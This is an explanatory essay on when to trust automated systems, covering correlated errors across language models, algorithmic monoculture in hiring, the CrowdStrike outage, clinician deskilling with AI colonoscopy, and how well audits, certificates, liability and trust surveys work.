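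Finally, people need to know when a system they aren't watching has stopped working. The American safety standard for AEB, Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), requires a vehicle to detect faults that leave its AEB below the required performance, including a blocked sensor, and notify the driver. The vehicle must also pass two tests for false braking. Carmakers were due to comply by September 2029, but FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* reports that the regulator has proposed moving the date to 2031. The proposal also adds procedures for checking that the fault warnings work.

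A system that reports only its failures may fail in a way that also prevents the report. If a backup program emails its owner only when something goes wrong, she will hear nothing whether every backup has succeeded or the program has stopped running. A weekly message saying that all is well doesn't fully solve this, since people are bad at noticing that a routine email hasn't arrived. It is safer to have a separate program check the date of the last successful backup and alert her if it is more than two days old.

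## What limits the damage when many people rely on the same machine?

Many people can each have good reason to trust a machine and still be in trouble if it fails them all at once. Suppose 1,000 hospitals keep their records on software that fails one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, about one hospital loses access to its records on a typical day, and its neighbours can take its urgent patients. If all the hospitals share one system that fails everywhere together, they all lose access on the same day, about once every three years on average. Each hospital's own risk is the same in both cases, so a hospital couldn't tell them apart by calibrating its trust in the software. A hospital choosing for itself would even be right to prefer the shared system if that system failed slightly less often than the alternatives.

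### Five advisers and a majority vote

Errors are correlated when several systems, or many users of one system, make them on the same cases. The more correlated the errors, the less a second opinion helps. Suppose someone puts a yes-or-no question to five advisers, each wrong 10% of the time, and follows the majority. If their errors are independent, at least three of them will be wrong about 0.9% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, as often as a single adviser.

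Real advisers usually fall somewhere in between. The table assumes that some questions mislead all five and that their other errors are independent.

| Share of each adviser's errors common to all five | Majority is wrong | A unanimous answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 0.002% |
| One-fifth | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Half | 5.1% | 6.5% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

Adding advisers reduces only the errors they make independently. If all advisers share half their errors, a panel of 1,000 would still be wrong about 5% of the time. People may also trust agreement too much. When advisers share only a fifth of their errors, a unanimous answer is wrong about 1,800 times as often as it would be if they were independent.

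### A better algorithm that makes hiring worse

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that it can be harmful even when the algorithm is more accurate than whatever it replaces and nothing unusual happens.

In one model, two firms each hire one person from the same applicants. Each firm ranks the applicants using either its own recruiter or an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking, while the recruiters make their errors independently. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked applicant still available.

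Suppose one of three applicants is outstanding and the other two are ordinary. A recruiter ranks the outstanding applicant first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The rest of the calculation uses the Mallows model, one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan analyse. In this model, the more pairs of applicants a ranking puts in the wrong order, the less likely it is.

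If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that chooses first hires her 60% of the time. When it doesn't, the other firm uses the same mistaken list, and she is next on it 69% of the time, so one of the firms hires her 87.6% of the time. If both use recruiters, the first firm hires her 57% of the time. When it doesn't, the other firm's recruiter makes a new judgment and prefers her to the remaining applicant 73% of the time, so one of them hires her 88.4% of the time.

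A firm that returns to its recruiter while its competitor keeps the algorithm reduces its chance of hiring her from 43.8% to 43.1%. Both firms therefore choose the algorithm, and both do worse than if neither had. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road can slow down every driver.

Their theorem is that, however accurate the recruiters are, some more accurate algorithm would have this effect if two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top applicant on either list must be better, on average, than the next one on that list. Second, the firm that chooses last must do better when its competitor used a less accurate ranking. The Mallows model always meets both conditions, but Plackett–Luce, another standard model, never meets the first, and sharing an algorithm does no harm in it. With 15 applicants and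 certain kinds of random error, a firm can do better by using the same ranking as its competitor.

The loss can also be very small. In the example above it is about 1%, and it disappears once the algorithm ranks the outstanding applicant first more than about 62% of the time. Kleinberg and Raghavan give an example where the loss is about 4% and another, with three firms, where it is about 0.2%. They can also construct much worse cases, in which the people hired cost more than they produce. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. The theorem is therefore a weak reason to reject an algorithm that is much better than people, though a better reason to be wary when everyone adopts one that is only slightly better.

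### Do language models make the same mistakes?

An organisation can use several language models, hoping each will catch the others' errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer. It used multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and 14,042 questions and the other with 349 models and 12,032 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the smaller leaderboard and 42% on the larger. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have matched 33% and 13% of the time.

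Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even across companies and architectures. Kim and colleagues report that Goel and colleagues, using another measure, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

Even independent models can agree more often than random guessing would predict, though. If one wrong option is plausible enough to attract 70% of wrong answers and two others attract 15% each, independent models will agree 54% of the time when both are wrong. Mistakes in the answer key would also inflate the figure, especially for the best models, which would agree on the right answer and be marked wrong. The results therefore don't show how much of the agreement comes from shared training. This matters less to someone who wants one model to check another, because the check fails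 whenever both give the same wrong answer, whatever the reason.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, and staff review only the questions on which a second model gives a different answer. If the second model is also wrong 10% of the time, but its errors are independent of the first model's, it will get 10 of those 100 questions wrong and repeat the first model's answer on about three. Staff will miss those three errors. If it instead gets 50 of the 100 wrong and repeats the first model's answer on 60% of those, staff will miss 30. The check is still worth having because it catches the other 70 errors, but it misses about ten times as many as an independent checker would.

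Kim and colleagues found the same problem when they used one model to grade others. The grader overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, particularly those from its own company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underestimated stronger models because it failed to credit correct answers to questions it had got wrong. The researchers recommend checking each combination of grader and model against questions with known answers. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier. Current ones may share fewer mistakes, but the link between accuracy and shared mistakes gives no reason to expect that.

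Shared judgements can also shut the same person out everywhere. In a simulation with real CVs, Kim and colleagues had each firm interview the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, each using a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.3%. But 20 perfect recruiters filling the same job would all interview the same quarter and exclude the other 75%, so exclusion alone doesn't prove that the models did anything wrong. The injustice is to a good applicant whom every firm rejects for the same mistaken reason.

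### How one update crashed millions of computers

A product's share of all computers is a poor guide to how much a society depends on it. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside a computer's operating system. The company released a routine update for Windows computers at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Computers that received the update crashed, restarted and crashed again. Microsoft estimated that this affected about 8.5 million devices, or under 1% of those running Windows, yet it caused major disruption at hospitals and airlines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*.

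CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to an update containing rules for detecting suspicious activity. The template for these rules had 21 fields, but the software supplied only 20 values. Earlier rules accepted anything in the 21st field, so the program never read it. One of the new rules required a particular value there, so the program read past the end of its list and crashed the computer.

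CrowdStrike had several checks, but none of them could catch a missing 21st value. Its tests accepted anything in that field, and the program that validated new rules was written on the assumption that all 21 values would arrive. Several earlier updates had worked only because they never used the field. Because the checks shared this flaw, passing all of them was little better evidence that an update was safe than passing one.

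CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* explains that computers running Linux or macOS didn't use the faulty file and kept working. Windows computers also kept working if they had other companies' security software or were offline until CrowdStrike withdrew the update, 78 minutes after releasing it. Southwest Airlines kept flying while Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over several days. China escaped most of the disruption because few organisations there used CrowdStrike. Those who escaped also depended on shared products, which happened not to fail that day, so they had not necessarily chosen better.

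Withdrawing the file didn't repair computers that could no longer start, and technicians had to fix many of them by hand. By CrowdStrike's count, the number of Windows computers online didn't return to about 99% of its usual level until 29 July.

### Do doctors lose skills they stop using?

When a shared machine fails, people can take over only if they still know how to do the work. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4%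 of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the patients differed before and after, and that statistical adjustment probably didn't fully correct for this.

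Another reason for doubt is that doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found without it before it was introduced. A change in patients or workload probably explains part of the fall, unless the doctors' skills had declined so much that the AI couldn't make up for it.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The Norwegian study counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, so the table's percentages can be compared only within each country.

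| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before they had it. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher, so a moderate decline is still possible. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, and they were also gaining general experience throughout.

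The two studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians worked without it for the whole final phase. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone. In an outage, however, doctors' performance on the first day without AI matters most, and the Norwegian averages could hide a brief dip because they cover the whole phase.

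The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost skill in medicine only in the Polish study, and another review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, calls the findings on colonoscopy inconsistent. It seems reasonable to treat loss of skill as a plausible risk of unknown size.

Even if doctors do lose skill, using the AI may still be a good choice. Suppose a doctor finds adenomas in 28% of patients before she starts using AI, 34% with it, and 22% without it once she is used to it. She still finds more on average than she did before, unless the AI is unavailable more than half the time. Most colonoscopies can also wait a few days while the AI is repaired. Lost skill is much more dangerous in work that can't wait, such as flying an aircraft or treating a heart attack, and wherever the person must also catch the machine's errors.

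### What the remedies cost

Using different suppliers makes a total failure less likely but partial failures more common. If the 1,000 hospitals split equally between two independent systems, each of which fails one day in 1,000, some hospitals will lose their records about two days in 1,000 instead of one. But usually only half the hospitals will be affected, and both systems will fail together only one day in a million. This is worthwhile if the working half can take the others' urgent patients.

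Using a mix of systems costs money and sometimes reduces accuracy. If one system makes wrong decisions in 10% of cases and another in 12%, moving half the cases from the first to the second adds one error per 100 decisions, in return for protection against a rare disaster. Each hospital would bear the expense and the extra errors while its neighbours shared the benefit, so a regulator or a large public buyer may have to arrange the mix.

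Products from different suppliers can still make the same errors. In Kim and colleagues' data, a Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. A buyer comparing two products should run both on cases with known answers and count the errors they share.

Staged release means sending an update to a few users and checking the results before sending it to more. CrowdStrike introduced this for its detection rules after the outage and gave customers more control over when and where they receive the rules. If the faulty update had gone to 1% of the affected computers first, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

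Staged release delays updates, which matters for security software because computers can be attacked while they wait. Suppose one update in 10,000 crashes computers, at a cost of £500 per computer. Immediate release would then cost an average of 5p per computer. If an attack that the update would have stopped costs £10,000, an hour's wait is worthwhile only if the chance of such an attack on a given computer in that hour is below about one in 200,000. This calculation understates the case for waiting, because 8.5 million simultaneous crashes do more harm than the same number spread over years. Staged release works best for obvious faults, because silent ones will go unnoticed unless someone checks the system's answers at each stage.

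An office that plans to fall back on manual processing should decide beforehand what to leave undone. If a program handles 10,000 claims a day and a clerk can handle 20, an office with 50 clerks can process only a tenth of the claims by hand. It could start with people who have no other income, for example, and perhaps repeat last month's payment to everyone else. Staff also need to rehearse, because a written plan may rely on a phone list stored on a computer that has crashed. Four rehearsal days a year would take up about 1.6% of working days.

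Regular practice without the machine may not be enough to preserve skill. Bainbridge argued that operators lose skills they seldom practise, but the Polish doctors worked without AI in 47% of their examinations after its introduction. If the AI did cause their decline, that much practice didn't prevent it. Scientific American quotes Yuichi Mori, who worked on both colonoscopy studies, as saying that there is no established solution yet. Hospitals could at least check for a decline by measuring doctors' unaided results on randomly chosen days and telling them how they did. If AI raises detection from 28% to 34%, switching it off for one examination in ten would lower the average detection rate by 0.6 percentage points.

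Finally, an organisation can limit how many decisions a system makes before someone checks them. Suppose a fault affects 2% of those 10,000 daily claims. A weekly check would come after 1,400 wrong decisions. If the agency pauses after the first 500 claims, about ten people will have received a wrong decision, and checking 100 of the claims at random gives it an 87% chance of finding at least one error. It can then fix the fault, or raise the limit to 5,000 if it finds nothing. At ten minutes each, the 100 checks take about 17 hours of work.

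The checker must use evidence that doesn't share the system's assumptions, which for Robodebt would have meant payslips. A much rarer fault would probably still get through, so the agency should keep its decisions easy to reverse and check more claims as it raises the limit.

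## When is calibrated trust the wrong goal?

Caps on the number of decisions a machine makes, staged releases and spot checks limit its damage even when people trust it too much. Some critics go further and argue that calibrated trust is the wrong aim. They say that some people have good reason to distrust a machine that works perfectly, that some decisions have no known right answer, and that it is odd to trust a machine at all. A more practical objection is that nobody has time to assess every system that affects them.

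### An accurate score can still do harm

Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, imagine a program, certified by independent agencies, that estimates a person's future risk of many illnesses. A health insurer uses it to raise some customers' premiums and turn others away. A customer might distrust the program because the insurer could profit by overestimating her risk (even if it never does), because she can't see how the program works, or because she thinks no machine should make such a serious decision. Paaßen and colleagues call this healthy distrust, which is caution towards a particular use of AI that can be justified even when the system works as specified.

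Suppose an insurer used to charge everyone £1,000 a year, but now charges one customer £3,000 because a program predicts that she will cost that much. If the prediction is right, she pays £2,000 more because the program is accurate, so improving its accuracy won't help her. But if her doctor used the same score to decide who should get an early scan, she would want it to be as accurate as possible. *Distrust of Artificial Intelligence* (Dwork and Minow, 2022) mentions a similar change of use in criminal justice, where tools meant to identify detainees who would need extra support after release were later used to determine whether to release them.

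Defenders of calibration can reply that trustworthiness includes the motives of whoever runs the system. Lee and See define trust in terms of a person's own goals and count a system's purpose among the grounds for trusting it. By that definition, the score deserves the insurer's trust but not the customer's, so a customer who distrusts it is well calibrated. The political theorist Russell Hardin, whom Dwork and Minow quote, held that we trust people whose interests partly include our own, typically because they want the relationship to continue. An insurer has little wish to keep a customer who costs more than she pays.

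This reply works for motives, although most experiments on calibration measure only accuracy. It doesn't settle whether a machine should do the job at all. Everett and colleagues point out that even if an AI could teach and grade as well as a human teacher, that wouldn't mean schools should use it instead. Parents might agree on how accurate the AI is and still disagree about whether schools should replace teachers with it.

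### People who never chose the machine

The sociologist Niklas Luhmann distinguished risk, which is possible damage from one's own decision, from danger, which is possible damage from outside. Getting wet is a danger where nobody has an umbrella, but once umbrellas are easy to buy, anyone who leaves home without one is taking a risk. The same thing can be a risk for one person and a danger for another. A government that runs a nuclear power station takes a risk, but it exposes people living across the border to a danger.

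Paaßen and colleagues apply Luhmann's distinction between risk and danger to AI. The insurer takes a risk by adopting the score, whereas its customers face a danger. Luhmann linked trust only to risk, so on his view it makes no sense to ask people to trust a system they had no part in choosing. They can still criticise it as citizens.

This is a stronger objection than the one about motives. Calibrated trust is useful mainly because it helps people decide when to follow a machine. Someone who must accept the machine's decision to get welfare payments or keep her job gains little from knowing how good the machine is. The families in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal would still have owed the money even if they had judged the tax authority's model perfectly. But an accurate judgement can help even people without a choice decide whether an appeal or a campaign is worth the effort. A right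 to appeal, or a competing insurer that doesn't use the score, would also turn some of the danger into a risk.

Paaßen and colleagues also reject the idea that trust and distrust are opposite ends of one scale. A patient may trust a program to measure a tumour but distrust its advice on treatment. Asked to rate her trust in it from 0 to 10, she might say 5, and so might someone who has never heard of the program. Duenas-Cid and Calzati (2023), in *Dis/Trust and data-driven technologies*, add that trust and distrust can arise in different ways. People may trust someone because they have seen no reason not to, while a few damaging facts are enough to create distrust. These are good arguments against measuring trust with one number, but they are compatible with calibration. Lee and See already wanted trust to differ between a system's functions.

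Distrust has drawbacks too. Paaßen and colleagues cite the psychologist Ruth Mayo, who calls it a "double-edged sword" because it makes people reject true information as well as false. They also cite experiments in which distrustful people did better in unusual situations, where routine strategies fail. They accept that healthy distrust could delay useful systems, but think the delay is worthwhile for many current uses of AI because of past discrimination and surveillance.

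Their account of healthy distrust includes vague unease, which makes it hard to tell healthy distrust from ordinary distrust. Their best test is to ask what the distrust relies on. A doctor who doubts a diagnosis relies on her experience of the disease, and a computer scientist may doubt it because she has noticed a flaw in the image. Someone repeating a rumour has no such basis. Distrust that passes this test looks much like calibrated trust in a system that deserves little trust, provided that calibration covers how people use the system as well as how accurate it is.

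### Decisions with no known right answer

In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) describe a hiker who reaches a fork in thick fog as a thunderstorm approaches. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. By the usual measure this was appropriate reliance, since the tool was right and the hiker followed it. But the hiker might have done better to wait for the fog to clear, turn back or call a more experienced hiker, and the usual measure leaves out those options.

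Benk and Sokol think calibration suits "small-world" problems, in which the possible outcomes are known and their probabilities can be known. In "large-world" problems, people may not know all their options or even exactly what they want. Following a machine's advice is one of several strategies for such problems, and others include sticking to a rule or taking small steps. The machine may also change the person's goals. If a chatbot convinces a student that salary matters most and then finds her the best-paid job, its advice is correct by a standard that it helped to create.

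Dwork and Minow raise a related problem about predictions. When a program estimates the chance that a student will graduate within four years, there is no fact yet to compare the estimate with, and it isn't clear what the probability of a one-off event means. A college can get round much of this by waiting to see who graduates and checking the estimates against the results. This is harder when nobody observes the outcome. Courts want to know who will reoffend, but the data only record who was arrested again, so a program can score well by predicting whom the police will arrest.

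The main reply comes from decision theory. Guo and colleagues' framework, for example, works only when the payoff is agreed. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* that researchers can't call a decision bad unless they have specified the problem well enough to identify a good one. Otherwise they can only describe what people did. Benk and Sokol answer that this requirement excludes the decisions that matter most.

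Some standard for judging the hiker's choice is necessary, though. Without one, the only evidence against the choice is the injury, and good decisions sometimes turn out badly. The standard can include more than distance. Suppose the left path takes an hour with a 5% chance of injury, and the right path takes 90 minutes with a 1% chance. If the hiker would walk an extra 100 hours to avoid an injury, the four-point reduction in risk is worth four hours of walking, far more than the extra half-hour the right path takes. The tool then gave the wrong advice, because it compared the paths' distances when the hiker needed to compare their safety.

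But most of the difficulty lies in getting those numbers, and in thinking of shelter at all. Benk and Sokol therefore want AI tools that help people work out their goals and options before they choose. That is sensible, although they report no test of such a tool. It would raise the question of calibration again, because it might list four options and leave out turning back. The hiker would need to know how often its lists omit something important, which its developers could find out by comparing them with lists from experienced guides. Calibration therefore still matters in large-world problems, but only for the parts that someone can check.

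### Reliance on machines and trust in people

Philosophers who say that people can rely on machines but not trust them often point to how people react when things go wrong. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier gives the example of Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who could tell the time by his regular habits. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have betrayed them. Likewise, a car that won't start hasn't betrayed its driver.

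Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, survey arguments about whether people can trust AI or only rely on it. The philosopher Mark Ryan considers three accounts of trust and thinks that none of them fits AI. If trust requires the other party to care about one's interests, or to have a moral obligation, a program doesn't qualify. If it requires only a good chance that the other party will perform, a program does qualify, but Ryan considers that reliance rather than trust. He would replace the term "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI". Ferrario and colleagues reply that people move from reliance to a simple form of trust when they stop monitoring a system, as a doctor might after many good results. Durán and Pozzi doubt that checking a system less often turns reliance into trust.

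The choice of words matters more for responsibility. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who argues that nobody should trust AI, warns that companies could escape blame by claiming that their systems are autonomous. The philosopher Margit Sutrop holds that talk of trust in AI is really about the people and institutions that develop and use it.

If Sutrop is right, people need to ask different questions. A patient would ask whether the hospital tested the program on people like her, and whether it would tell her about a mistake. She might trust the developer but distrust the hospital, which may have bought the program to save on staff. Accuracy would no longer be enough, because a company that hides rare failures betrays even the customers who never suffer one. An apology would also make more sense from a company, which can promise to pay for a repair and then do so, than from a chatbot, whose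 apology commits nobody to anything.

Durán and Pozzi object that developers can't always foresee what a system that learns will do, so it isn't clear that they have betrayed anyone when it fails. This may excuse a particular error. But people expect dog owners to use a lead even though owners can't predict every bite, and unpredictability likewise doesn't excuse releasing a system without limits or monitoring.

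### Evidence that people can judge

Placing trust in people doesn't reduce the number of judgements anyone has to make. Suppose 60 automated systems affect a person each year and each takes five hours to assess properly. She would need 300 hours, or about eight working weeks, and she still wouldn't have access to most of the records.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued since her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, that institutions should stop trying to increase trust, because more trust is good only if it goes to those who deserve it. An institution should first become trustworthy, which for O'Neill means competent, honest and reliable, and then give people evidence of this that they can use. In a 2013 talk, *What We Don't Understand About Trust*, she gives the example of a shop that takes back socks without asking questions. The shop has made itself vulnerable to its customers,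 who can trust it without knowing how socks are made.

A benefits office could do something similar by paying £200 to everyone whose claim its program wrongly rejects. If the program handles 100,000 claims a year and wrongly rejects 1% of them, the promise costs £200,000. At 5%, it costs £1 million. An office that knew its program was bad would be reluctant to make the promise, so the offer alone would give claimants some evidence that the program was good. But while people notice when socks don't fit, many claimants won't know that a rejection was wrong, so the office would have to look for errors itself or let someone else do it.

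O'Neill's approach also explains why publishing everything is not enough. Dwork and Minow note that even expert auditors usually can't interpret the features a learning program has constructed from its data, so they learn little from access to the code. Durán and Pozzi add that if a second program is used to explain the first, someone has to check that the explanation is accurate, and if she uses a third program to do so, its output has to be checked too.

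O'Neill still wants people to trust the right institutions, so she shares the aim of calibration. She disagrees mainly about who should do the work. If institutions must supply good evidence, people don't have to investigate each system, but they do have to decide whose evidence to believe.

### What audits, certificates and liability can supply

Auditors can examine records that the public never sees, but they check only what they are asked to check. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. The audit compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, but it doesn't measure whether the people selected are good at the job. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. Because employers largely judge for themselves whether the law covers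 their tools, the researchers couldn't tell how many of the others had broken it.

Who pays the auditor matters too. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. These auditors often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was above it. In the experiment, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. Auditors then reported more honestly, and the factories polluted less. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on AI audits, but the incentives are similar. The EU leaves the assessment of AI risks mainly to the companies and doesn't require them to consult the people affected, according to *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich,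 Morosoli and colleagues, 2026).

A certificate summarizes an assessment so that people can read it at a glance. Its value depends on how often the certifier rejects bad systems. Suppose 80 of 100 systems are good. A strict certifier passes 76 of the good ones and 4 of the bad ones, so 95% of certified systems are good. A lax one passes the same 76 and 16 of the bad ones, so only 83% are good, barely more than the 80% among all systems. The two certificates could look identical. Everett and colleagues warn of "machine washing", in which developers use such labels to win trust they don't deserve, much as companies exaggerate how green their products are. Even an accurate certificate describes the system as it was when the certifier tested it, and an update may change the system the following week.

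Liability, by contrast, doesn't require the public to judge anything in advance. If a company must pay for the harm its system does, it has a reason to make the system safer, and victims receive compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that its maker was careless. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so the insurer's customer or someone wrongly refused a loan would have to use other laws. Liability also comes too late to prevent the first injury, and it has little effect on errors that victims never discover.

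All three depend on institutions that people must also trust. Dwork and Minow point out that outside review won't create trust if people distrust the reviewers. Someone has to check the checkers, as the researchers did in Gujarat, but the process doesn't have to go on forever. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka, whom Duenas-Cid and Calzati discuss, argues that trust needs some "institutionalized distrust", such as routine oversight. Ordinary people can then be less suspicious because it is someone else's job to be suspicious for them. Dwork and Minow give the example of X-rays, which people came to trust widely after public distrust led to regulation, professional training and safety standards.

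### What trust surveys measure

Governments and companies often cite surveys of how much people trust AI. The largest recent one is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), by the University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting network KPMG. KPMG helped fund the study, but the university's researchers ran it independently. They surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries, about 1,000 in each, between November 2024 and January 2025.

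| | Advanced economies | Emerging economies |
|---|---|---|
| Trust AI systems | 39% | 57% |
| Accept their use | 65% | 84% |
| Use AI regularly | 58% | 80% |
| Have had some training in AI | 32% | 50% |

The headline result was that 54% of people were "wary" about trusting AI. The press release, Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025), instead describes more than half as "unwilling" to trust it. These claims differ because the wary group seems to include people who were unsure. Gillespie and colleagues describe the corresponding group in advanced economies as "unwilling or unsure". Having no opinion may be the most sensible response to a question about AI in general.

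The samples matched each country's population by age, gender and region, but people who join online panels may differ from the rest of the population in other ways. Half of all respondents had been to university. Gillespie and colleagues report that the gap between advanced and emerging economies remains after they allow for age and education. Everett and colleagues add that people in different countries may use rating scales or understand the same question differently.

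Even a perfect survey of this kind couldn't show whether the trust was deserved. Suppose a system works well for 90% of a country's people and badly for the rest, and everyone judges it by their own experience. Then 90% will trust it, and everyone will be right. In a second country, the system works badly for everyone, but only 10% have found out. Again 90% will trust it, but they will be wrong. The first country is realistic. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru found that commercial programs of the time misidentified the gender of up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

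Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. In 17 countries that the Melbourne team had also surveyed in late 2022, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% to 67%, while willingness to rely on AI fell in most of them. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people had become more realistic, which is plausible, but AI systems also improved a great deal in those two years. Without a measure of how good the systems were, nobody can say whether people had been too trusting before or had become too wary.

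People's accounts of what would increase their trust are also a poor guide to what would justify it. Four in five said they would be more willing to trust an AI system with safeguards such as human oversight or outside checks. But human reviewers miss many of a machine's errors, so a company could gain trust by appointing a reviewer without making its decisions much better. In the researchers' model, beliefs about institutions, including whether current laws are adequate, were the strongest influence on trust, yet most people didn't know of any law or policy that applied to AI.

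Policymakers learn more from narrower questions. Respondents in the Melbourne study trusted AI in healthcare more than AI in human resources, a difference that the overall figure doesn't show. Kieslich and colleagues asked a representative sample of 488 Germans which risks and benefits they saw in each of two legal uses of AI, giving advice and settling disputes, and how they weighed the risks against the benefits. The answers show what people want from a legal chatbot, though not whether it gives good advice, and researchers could then test whether it delivers what people want. A court could use both kinds of evidence before adopting such a system, but it would learn almost nothing from the share of Germans who trust "AI".
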